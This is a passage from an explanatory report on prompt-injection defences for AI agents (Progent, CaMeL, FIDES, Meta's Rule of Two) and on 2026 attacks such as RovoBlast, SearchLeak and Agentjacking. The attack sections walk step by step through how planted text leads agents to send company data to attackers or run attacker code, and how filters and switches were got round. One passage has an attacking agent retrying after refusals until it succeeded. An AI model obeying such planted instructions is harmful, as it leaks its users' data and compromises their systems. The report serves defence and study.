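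## 2025 to 2026: software that limits an agent's actions task by task

The designers of this software assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text. The rule of thumb in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* is that an attacker can get an agent to do anything its user could ask for. The software puts an ordinary program between the model and its tools. This program compares each action the model proposes with fixed rules, then carries it out, refuses it or asks a person. It does not need to recognise an attack, and although rewording a planted instruction may fool the model, it doesn't change the rules.

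Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard reliably with current language models, so designers have to give up some of what the agent can do. The designs published in 2025 differ in how much they restrict the agent. Meta's rule removes a whole capability from a session, while two systems from Google DeepMind and Microsoft block individual data transfers.

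### Two capabilities out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires human approval or another reliable check when an agent can, in one session, process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or data, and change state or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that a spammer could instruct to forward the user's inbox. The designer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, confine it to a test environment with no real mail, or let it read everything but require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. Each choice prevents the spammer's instructions from making the assistant send the user's mail to the spammer.

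A designer can apply the rule before anyone writes code. Meta supports it with worked examples but no benchmark, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those of the other designs. The rule's drawback is clear on a help desk, where an agent that reads strangers' tickets, looks up other customers' records and sends replies has all three properties, so a person must approve the replies.

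Meta allows an agent's abilities to change during a session. An agent can browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits research but not help-desk work, where the agent has to communicate at the end. Meta also concedes that users may confirm warnings blindly and that requiring approval is poorly suited to agents that work in the background.

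### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text has less influence over its actions. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service chatbot built this way could send a customer a link to her last order or direct her to the password settings. Text planted in the order could not affect the chatbot, but it could not answer questions about the order's contents either.

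A less restrictive agent plans all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

Another approach gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer. For example, an agent that collects invoices could request a yes or no on whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it could not affect the other files or make the agent email them to an attacker.

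Willison proposed a more general version in 2023, with two models. The privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model receives only a name for each of the quarantined model's answers, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool runs. If the privileged model writes its plan as a program, it can combine many such steps.

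The sixth pattern guards against manipulation by the user. The software deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a database query, so a customer who asks for a car quote can't also get the model to offer a discount.

### A policy for every tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each of an agent's tool calls against a written policy, without changing the agent itself. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages to one named person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

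In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the policy expands to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy limits Slack messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy doesn't allow sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

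Nobody could write such policies by hand for every request, so a language model drafts the first one and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Because planted text might fool that model too, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. Progent automatically applies a new policy that allows nothing the old one blocked, but any expansion needs approval.

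Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks and on ASB, a second benchmark with ten agent scenarios:

| Benchmark | Attack success rate without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

They report that the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before. They also made the test harder by automatically approving every expansion, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the policies instead, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to approve.

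Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that specified the trusted tools reduced the failure rate to zero.

These benchmarks use mostly fixed attacks, so they overstate how well some defences work. Meta-SecAlign, the trained model that Nasr and colleagues broke in almost every case, had an attack success rate of only 4.8% in the Progent tests before Progent was switched on. Progent blocks a forbidden call however the attack is worded, so its result should hold up better. But an attacker can still cause the model that drafts the policies to make mistakes.

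*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a theoretical survey from March 2026, criticizes Progent because it depends on correct policies and because its updates may loosen limits after the agent reads planted text. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody refuses the looser limits.

A rule about tools and arguments also does little to trace where the contents of a message came from. A help desk's policy must allow the agent to reply on the customer's ticket. If the task also requires the agent to read other tickets, Progent can't detect whether the reply contains another customer's details.

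### One ticket reply through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") tracks where data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in his own two-model design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. In Willison's design, the quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the address.

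In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the plan and records which values came from which others. If Bob's address came from untrusted text and isn't already on a trusted list, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

Suppose a support engineer gives such an agent the request "summarise this ticket and reply to the customer". With a suitable policy, it would go as follows:

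1. The privileged model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the ticket. It writes a plan with three steps: fetch this ticket, have the quarantined model summarise it, and post the summary as a reply to the customer.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket. It labels the text untrusted and records who may read it, namely this customer and the support staff.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. A planted instruction may mislead it, but it has no tools and can't alter the plan. The summary inherits the ticket's labels.
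4. Before posting, the interpreter applies the policy for replies. It checks that the recipient comes from Jira's own record of who filed the ticket, and not from the ticket's text. It also checks that this customer may read everything that went into the summary.
5. If both checks succeed, the interpreter posts the reply. Otherwise it blocks the reply or asks the engineer.

The planted instruction in Cato's Jira demonstration would fail here because the plan contains no step that fetches other tickets. If the engineer had asked for a reply based on similar tickets, the plan would legitimately fetch them, but the content check in step 4 would stop the reply. Jira's own permission checks could not make the comparison in step 4.

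The content check would also stop a harmless reply. If an engineer wanted to pass on a fix that worked for another customer, without naming anyone, the summary would still carry the other ticket's label, so a person would have to approve it.

CaMeL's developers claim that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but also write that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison called it the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. CaMeL is harder to install than Progent, which sits between an existing agent and its tools. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) object in *A2AS* that CaMeL adds delay and processing overhead and requires developers to restructure their applications. They were promoting a rival framework that relies partly on the model's own reasoning, but Shi and colleagues agree that CaMeL requires restructuring and add that it reduces the number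 of tasks an agent completes.

### FIDES and its labels

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but lets the agent revise its plan as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and can also list the people who may read it. When an agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people who may read both items may read the result:

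readers(A and B combined) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Microsoft illustrates this with an employee, Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also emailed Alex. The permitted readers of a reply that draws on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he would be in both sets and the agent could send him the reply. This example involves no attack, but the rule applies whether the model is careless or manipulated.

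Employees sometimes want to share material with people who don't already have access to it. FIDES therefore allows certain actions, such as sending an email, if either the recipients may already read the material or no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send it. This lets a user have the agent share a file with someone new, while preventing planted instructions from making the agent send it to people without access.

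To keep that influence out, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model behind a variable name, as in Willison's two-model design. The main model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about the text, or read the text itself. Reading it makes the rest of the session untrusted, which rules out actions such as sending money or changing a password.

A compromise is to give the main model very little information. If a user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested in her latest emails, the quarantined model can return only a yes or no, and later fill in the date and participants without showing them to the main model. Costa and colleagues think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack, though a stranger who emails the user can still determine which answer the main model receives.

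In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off. When both agents worked under the rules, no attack succeeded against either one. The security therefore comes from the rules, and FIDES's hidden variables let the agent do more work without breaking them.

With no attack under way, FIDES completed 50.0% of its tasks, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, while the unprotected agent completed 84.3%. A company that replaced an unprotected GPT-4o agent with FIDES would have lost about two in every five tasks the old agent could do. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent worked under the same rules as FIDES and completed only 41.9%.

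### What the guarantees leave out

This kind of guarantee covers only whether the agent follows the policy. Somebody still has to write the policy, keep it current and label the data correctly. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden. Willison, despite two decades of experience in application security, finds even Amazon's cloud permissions hard to reason about.

Labels can be wrong even when the software works. GitHub's MCP server can now label issues from private repositories as trusted, on the assumption that only insiders write there. If a company automatically copied customers' emails into a private repository, as some companies copy them from Zendesk into Jira, a stranger's text would be labeled as trusted.

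A planted instruction could also make the agent write something false. In the ticket example, the summary could say that the company has agreed to a refund. The reply would go to the right customer and contain nothing confidential, so it would pass both checks. Costa and colleagues excluded such cases from their count, including one in which the attacker got an AI travel agent to praise a particular destination. They point out that the software could mark the text as untrusted on the screen or refuse to use it, although refusing would further limit what the agent can do.

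The rules also allow some actions that an attacker might want. The FIDES policy let a planted instruction create a calendar event with no participants, since that leaked nothing, and let an agent post certain Slack messages without a link. These actions are minor, but an agent with permission to close tickets or issue refunds could do more harm without exceeding its permissions. A policy can cap the amount of a refund, but a rule that identifies which customers deserve one is harder to write.

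FIDES also treats the user's messages and tool descriptions as trustworthy, but many of the attacks Chen and colleagues tested altered tool descriptions. None of these designs would detect an attacker who gives orders as the user, as in BodySnatcher, or who takes a token and calls the other system directly.

### Whether useful agents can work within the limits

An August 2026 SC Media article by an employee of the security company Sophos argues that the agents people want must read private data, take in outside material and act on both. It calls the resulting risk "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilot projects fail when companies restrict their agents too heavily.

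Progent's results seem to contradict this, since the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But Progent restricts the agent less, letting it keep reading and choosing its next step from what it reads, as long as the policy allows the resulting call. The FIDES evaluation tests the objection better, because Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether an agent could plan the steps without reading the data first. The table gives results for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that used the hidden variables more competently than GPT-4o. These runs included no attacks, and the averages weight the four environments equally.

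| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by an ordinary agent, no rules | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Completed by an ordinary agent under the rules | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| Completed by FIDES under the rules | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| Tasks whose steps an agent could plan in advance | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 74.6% |

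Ideally, FIDES would complete every task in the last row. It came very close in banking and Slack, so a better model would complete few additional tasks there under the same rules. It fell well short in office work and travel, and the model probably caused much of that gap. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it did not need. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so a current one might complete many of the missed tasks, but nobody appears to have repeated the test.

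The figures are approximate, because AgentDojo credits lucky guesses. One agent recommended the right hotel without being able to see any of the ratings.

The objection is therefore too broad. An agent can plan every step in advance when it summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague, even though the task involves private data, untrusted text and an outgoing message. The difficulty comes when the agent has to choose its actions based on outside text. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Software that checks only where text came from cannot distinguish a bill that names the account to pay from a planted instruction that names the attacker's account. Either a person has to approve the payment or the company has to vouch for the file.

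A help desk has both kinds of work. "Summarise this ticket and reply" has a fixed plan, but for "process this ticket", the next step depends on text a stranger wrote. A company could restrict the second request by having the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as answering, asking for details or passing the ticket to a colleague. An attacker could then influence the choice but could not add an action to the list. Costa and colleagues describe this technique but did not test it, so its effect on the completion rate is unknown.

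### Adoption by October 2026

SC Media reported that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. This still appears to be true of software that protects users by default. But Microsoft had already begun to ship FIDES as an option. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published on 20 May, announced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers building their own agents. The feature includes the two-model design.

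Microsoft demonstrates this approach with an agent that sorts issues in a public repository. An attacker plants an instruction for the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may obey and open the file, but the file's contents are labeled private, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public material. The software blocks the comment and can ask a person to decide.

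Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add an experimental, opt-in version to Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. With suitable labels, it would stop the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Labels are less restrictive than Invariant's proposed limit of one repository per session, because an agent can work across several private repositories and can no longer post publicly only once it has read both private and untrusted material. The Copilot feature does not yet cover all of GitHub's tools, or any other company's MCP servers.

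Each MCP request carries the labels in a field reserved for extra information. A server that supports them can check whether untrusted text influenced a call, which an ordinary request doesn't show. Microsoft plans to propose adding the labels to the protocol. It has already released a gateway that adds them to existing servers, but someone has to write the labelling code and assign a policy for each tool.

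Researchers have kept looking for designs that need less preparation. *CARI*, an October 2026 paper about attacks on coding agents, lists two, VIGIL and AttriGuard. They check a proposed action before it takes effect, either by validating it or by testing whether untrusted text caused it.

Developers who use Microsoft's version now have to label their own data sources. If they forget one, Agent Framework treats everything from it as trusted and public, so a planted instruction from that source passes the checks. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but agents would run into blocked actions and approval requests more often, because once an agent has read anything untrusted, the rest of its session normally stays untrusted.

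## 2026: attacks through Atlassian Rovo, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Sentry

While software like FIDES was still experimental, vendors kept connecting ordinary assistants to more systems. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, searches Jira and Confluence, and customers can link it to more than 50 other platforms, including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. In Cato's 2025 attack, an engineer had to connect Claude to Jira first. Nobody has to do this with Rovo, because Atlassian switches it on by default on its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans and lets everyone in the organisation use it, according to The Hacker News.

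In 2026, security companies published two attacks on Rovo, two on Microsoft's Copilot assistants and one on coding agents that read error reports. The researchers who attacked the coding agents also got agents at real companies to run their test code, whereas earlier demonstrations had mostly used accounts that researchers had set up themselves.

### RovoBlast

A web link can carry text for the page that it opens. Atlassian used this to let a link open Rovo's chat with a question already filled in. In Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), researchers at the data security company Varonis showed that Rovo did not wait for the user to send the question. The attack went as follows:

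1. The attacker writes a link to Rovo's genuine web page, puts an instruction in it and sends it to an employee.
2. The employee, who is already logged in to Atlassian, clicks the link.
3. Rovo treats the instruction as her own request and carries it out with her permissions.
4. Rovo finds the data that the attacker wants and sends it to his server.

Rovo showed no warning and no sign that the session had started from a link. The attacker didn't need to know which company the employee worked for, because Atlassian filled in her default organisation if the link didn't specify one.

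In RovoBlast, unlike in the Jira ticket attack, the instruction reached the model as the user's own message. The attacker's orders in BodySnatcher arrived the same way. Neither instruction ranking nor FIDES's labels would therefore have treated the text as someone else's. But the flaw is much easier to fix than prompt injection in general, because the page can stop running text that the user has not sent.

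Varonis emphasised ResearchAgent, a part of Rovo that browses websites on its own to answer research questions. An agent that can visit any site and post there can also send data out. The disclosure record on Bugcrowd, a site that handles reports of flaws for companies, describes another way to do this. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker had Rovo look up a secret and then request an image from the researcher's server, with the secret in the image's address. In the recorded test, the secret was a private API key from a Confluence page.

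According to the record, the technique also worked on Jira and on data that Rovo reached through its SharePoint and Outlook connectors. A flaw in an Atlassian page could therefore expose files and email that a company stored with Microsoft, regardless of any protections in Microsoft's own assistant.

Varonis went further and wrote that Rovo had access to essentially everything an organisation stores across its connected platforms. Varonis had asked Rovo to list its own sources, but a model's account of what it can reach may be wrong. Rovo also uses delegated access, meaning it acts with the user's permissions, so the damage would depend on what the person who clicked was allowed to access.

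loacker reported the flaw on 4 November 2025. Atlassian accepted the report two months later and paid a reward of $6,000, but it did not deploy a fix until 8 July 2026. Varonis published its account on 7 August.

### The web search switch

Two days before Varonis published, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described an attack on Rovo that didn't use a special link. In PromptArmor's example, an employee uploads a guide to organising a backlog of tickets and asks Rovo to organise hers. The guide contains a planted instruction. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the end of a web address the attacker chose, and opens the address. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in his server's log. If the employee returns to the chat later, she finds only sensible suggestions about her tickets.

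Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor's attack worked even with web search turned off. The setting removed Rovo's tool for searching the web but left its separate tool for opening a web address. The attack didn't need search because the attacker had supplied the address.

The setting may still work as Atlassian designed it. The Hacker News describes it as an option that lets users add public websites to Rovo's sources. Turning it off would then keep search results out of Rovo's answers, but wouldn't necessarily stop Rovo from sending company data out. An administrator could easily assume that it did both. Atlassian's page about the setting doesn't say whether it covers an address that Rovo composes and opens on its own.

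Rovo can write what it has read into any URL it opens, so its retrieval tool can send data as well as fetch pages. PromptArmor traced the flaw to the lack of any check on URLs the agent had built itself. Such a check would have blocked this attack whether web search was on or off.

The switch for Rovo itself has a similar gap. Administrators can block Rovo for a particular app, but on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available if any of those apps still has Rovo enabled. In both cases the switch is named after one feature, but several features may provide the capability an attacker needs. A company that relies on a switch to keep data in should test the capability directly. For example, an administrator could turn web search off, ask the agent to open an address on a server the company controls, and check whether a request arrives.

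PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the malicious content and make a request. The objection is fair for an uploaded file, which the employee must find and choose to use. PromptArmor adds that the planted text could instead come from a support ticket or a connected service. That would be closer to EchoLeak, where the attacker's email arrived without any help from the victim. PromptArmor's published example uses only the uploaded file, but it does show that Rovo sent the data without asking anyone to approve the request.

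PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August while Rovo was still vulnerable. Atlassian had fixed RovoBlast four weeks earlier, which according to loacker stopped links from running instructions. But a way to get data out of Rovo, much like the one in the Bugcrowd record, apparently still worked.

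The Hacker News could not confirm a fix when it checked on 8 August, and the flaw's status since then is uncertain. The controls Atlassian announced on 29 September cover external AI tools that connect through MCP, so the announcement doesn't show whether Rovo's own retrieval tool is safe.

### SearchLeak

Varonis had used similar links against Microsoft before it turned to Rovo. In January 2026 it published Reprompt, an attack in which a single click made Copilot Personal, the consumer version, send out its user's data. Varonis had reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, described a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, calendars and files.

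Copilot could not reach the internet directly in this attack, so it could not simply open the attacker's address as Rovo did. The data left in several steps:

1. An employee clicks a link to Microsoft's own search page. The link contains an instruction, and Copilot follows it as though it were her search.
2. Copilot finds an email and writes its subject line into the address of an image in the answer.
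3. Microsoft has a safeguard that turns such images into harmless text, but it acts only when the answer is complete. The employee's browser displays the answer as it arrives, so it requests the image before the safeguard acts.
4. The browser may load images only from approved sites. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is on the list, and the image's address leads to Bing's tool for searching by picture.
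5. To analyse the picture, Bing's servers request it from the attacker's server. The request contains the subject line.

The list of approved sites, as written, controlled which sites the employee's browser could contact, but not what those sites did afterwards. EchoLeak had used a Microsoft Teams service in the same way a year earlier. A company deciding whether to approve a site therefore needs to know who owns it and whether it will fetch an address that a stranger supplies. Varonis recommends reviewing approved sites for this ability and making output safe before the browser displays any of it.

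Varonis's published walkthrough steals the subject line of an email. Many services put login codes in subject lines, and a code can remain valid for several minutes. Varonis also listed salary information, acquisition plans and other private files among the data at risk. That is plausible, because Copilot could search those files too, but a long document is much harder to fit into a web address than a subject line.

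Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. That is a medium rating, given because the attack requires a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. It said it had no evidence of malicious use.

The disclosures of EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak span a year, and Reprompt affected a different product from the other two. The Next Web was therefore too harsh on Microsoft when it counted them as three disclosures in six months, each of which got past protections that the previous fix should have provided. Still, a link attack worked again five months after Reprompt, this time in the enterprise version. This surprised Varonis, and it suggests that Microsoft had not dealt with the technique across its products.

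### Agentjacking

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page can send Sentry a report for the developers to read. Sending a report requires a key, which any visitor can read because the code runs on their computer. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it lets its holder submit reports but not read them.

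That was reasonable while only people read the reports, since a false one would mostly waste a developer's time. But a coding agent connected to Sentry through MCP can read a report and then run commands on the developer's computer. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), dated 9 June, named the attack that exploits this "Agentjacking".

An outsider uses the public key to submit a false error report to Sentry. When a developer asks her agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry, the agent fetches the false report along with the real ones. The false report contains an instruction to run a command that downloads a software package from a public registry. The attacker has copied the layout of Sentry's own advice on resolving errors, so the instruction looks like it came from Sentry. The agent runs the command, and the package has the same rights on the machine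 as the developer.

Tenet Security made its own package for the test. A criminal's package could search for cloud keys, login tokens and the addresses of private code repositories. Code on a developer's machine can use any credential it finds there and open its own connection to the attacker, so it could do more damage than the agent in the Jira attack, which was limited to the tools that Atlassian's server offered.

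According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, agents ran the code even after the researchers had told them to ignore untrusted data. This is consistent with the results for other defences that rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data.

Tenet also claimed that ordinary security products cannot catch the attack because every action in it is authorised. This is convincing up to the point where the package runs. Until then, the attacker lives off the land, using Sentry, the MCP connection and the agent as the company set them up. But the package is the attacker's own code, and if it steals credentials, it is malware in the usual sense. Security software that ignored Tenet's test package might have detected one that steals credentials, though it could also have missed a newly written one.

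### Sentry's answer

Tenet told Sentry about the flaw on 3 June, six days before the date of its report. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Sentry acknowledged the flaw but declined to fix its root cause, saying it was "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific piece of text. Hackread's *Agentjacking* identifies this as the text in Tenet's own test, so different text would not trigger the filter.

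Sentry's reason has merit because the platform has to accept reports from browsers it doesn't control and cannot reliably tell a forged error from a real one. Genuine error messages also contain many kinds of text, including whatever a user typed before the crash. Even Tenet considered a full fix by the platform difficult, because the underlying problem is that agents treat a tool's output as instructions.

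However, Sentry could do more about the disguise. Its MCP server passed on the attacker's formatting, which made part of the attacker's message look like Sentry's own guidance. Sentry could show everything inside a report as plain text and mark it as coming from outside. The false advice would then no longer look official, though an agent might still obey it, as Supabase found when it wrapped database results in warnings.

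Tenet later showed how a false report could gain credibility from a second agent. SecurityWeek describes a test in which Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, read the report and proposed the fake fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then received the proposal and ran the attacker's code. Marking the report as untrusted would help only if Seer's proposal kept the mark. CaMeL and FIDES pass labels on in this way, but the label must also be kept when output moves from one company's agent to another's.

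In a laboratory test with two separate AI sessions, Tenet used an AI agent to develop its follow-up attack. Each time the target refused, the attacking agent learned from the refusal and tried again until it succeeded.

### What Tenet's figures count

News reports on Agentjacking repeated three numbers, often in the same sentence, although they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | What remains unclear |
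|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Organisations with a public Sentry key that would accept a false report | How many of them use an agent that reads Sentry |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on a planted report, in Tenet's summary; organisations, in several news reports | How many organisations received a planted report |
| 85% | Successful attacks in controlled tests with several coding agents | How many attempts there were, and what counted as one |

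The first figure is a poor measure of how many companies an attacker could break into. Sentry intends the key to be public, so an organisation can appear in the count because it uses Sentry as documented. A planted instruction has no effect if the organisation's developers read their error reports themselves rather than through an AI agent.

Tenet Security wrote that it saw "100+ agents" act on planted errors, which is the most important figure because it measures what agents did. TechSpective (2026) and Hackread refer instead to agents at more than 100 organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion. The two counts would match only if Tenet counted one agent per organisation.

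The 85% cannot be a share of the 2,388 exposed organisations, because that would be about 2,030 organisations. The Hacker News links it to tests on over 100 organisations, while The Next Web's *Agentjacking* presents it as the success rate in controlled tests of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The figure could still describe the field tests if Tenet counted each organisation once and tested roughly 120 or more, which would give over 100 successes.

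One practical reason to doubt this is that an outsider who plants a report learns of a success only when the package contacts their server. They learn nothing if an agent reads the report and refuses, or if no agent reads it. Tenet would have needed to see both successes and refusals to calculate a rate, which is easy on its own machines and hard at another company. The 85% may therefore be the success rate among agents that read the planted report. If so, it would overstate an attacker's chances against a randomly chosen company, whose developers may never ask an agent to read the report.

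Even without a reliable rate, the field test is better evidence than another laboratory demonstration. It shows that developers at real companies had connected agents to Sentry and that those agents ran a stranger's code. Neither The Hacker News nor Hackread reports whether the agents ran it without asking or developers approved it without reading it, which are different problems. They also don't say whether the companies had agreed to take part.

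Tenet had a commercial reason to publish striking numbers. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after the report's date. Tenet argues that such attacks can now be stopped only at the moment the agent acts. It also released a free tool meant to protect Cursor and Claude Code.

### Enter, Evade, Escape

In its article on RovoBlast, Varonis proposed describing attacks on AI assistants in three stages: text from outside becomes an instruction ("Enter"), the attack gets past any controls ("Evade"), and the data gets out ("Escape"). The table applies these stages to the four main attacks.

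| Attack | Enter | Evade | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| RovoBlast | Link that fills in the chat | Rovo ran the text without confirmation and put up little resistance | ResearchAgent, or an image request in the Bugcrowd record |
| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | Planted text in an uploaded file | The web search setting did not cover the retrieval tool | Web address that Rovo built and opened |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | The browser loaded the image before the safeguard acted | Bing's search by picture |
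| Agentjacking | False error report | The text looked like Sentry's own advice | Code running on the developer's machine |

Varonis presented the scheme partly as an addition to Willison's lethal trifecta, because SearchLeak worked without direct internet access. The two differ less than that suggests, since Willison had already counted images and links as ways to communicate externally. Willison's test is useful when designing a system, and the Varonis scheme when investigating where a particular attack could have failed. The last stage of the Varonis scheme fits Agentjacking poorly, because an attacker who can run code on a developer's machine can also change or delete things without taking any data.

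Atlassian closed the entry point that RovoBlast used, but PromptArmor could still get data out by planting text in a file. Sentry's filter recognises one wording of a false report. Neither change limits what an agent can send or run after it has accepted an instruction. A check on addresses that Rovo had built itself might have blocked both RovoBlast's image request and PromptArmor's attack, which would have made it more useful than a fix for either entry point alone. Microsoft has patched SearchLeak, but the published accounts of the fix don't identify which weaknesses it repaired.

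All of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. The evidence for the flaws varies. Atlassian paid for the RovoBlast report and fixed the flaw, and Microsoft gave SearchLeak an official record and credited the researcher. Sentry accepted that Tenet had found a real problem, but that doesn't confirm Tenet's figures. Atlassian acknowledged PromptArmor's report but has not publicly confirmed its contents. The Hacker News treated the failure of the web search switch as a single-source claim.

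A vendor's patch is evidence only that an attack was possible. Varonis wrote that one click was "usually" enough to make Rovo retrieve and summarise sensitive data, but neither Varonis nor PromptArmor gave an attack success rate. Varonis advises customers to test their own systems periodically with planted instructions.

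## 2025 to 2026: what real attackers have done, and why it is hard to detect

In Tenet Security's field test of Agentjacking, researchers got agents at real companies to run code from a package that stole nothing. Criminals have attacked agents and integrations too. The best evidence comes from two thefts in August 2025, for which investigators have described both the method and the losses. Researchers have also found instructions planted on public web pages, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that any agent obeyed them. Security consultants have also broken into companies' agents with permission, which shows that an attack can work on a real company's system but not that criminals have tried it.

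### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that sells software to sales teams. Customers can connect it to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other systems, and each connection depends on an access token. A single break-in at Salesloft could therefore expose tokens for many companies. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice from the law firm McDermott to its clients, reports that Salesloft confirmed such a break-in, in which intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

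From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce data. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, written for Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The thieves counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's system. They looked up users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and requested support cases up to 10,000 at a time. They then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud service and Snowflake, a data platform. Support cases are a promising place to look because people sometimes paste login details into them when asking for help.

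Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. According to McDermott, some affected companies believed the thieves wanted customers' contact details and support records to use in later attacks. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but it did not name them in its advisory. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reported that the campaign had compromised hundreds of Salesforce customers.

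On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft had wrongly indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the integration and told every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the product as potentially compromised. The thieves could reach only the mail accounts specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

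CyberScoop's headline accurately linked this theft to an AI agent, but nobody persuaded an agent to do anything. The thieves would have done equally well with tokens from a program that contained no language model.

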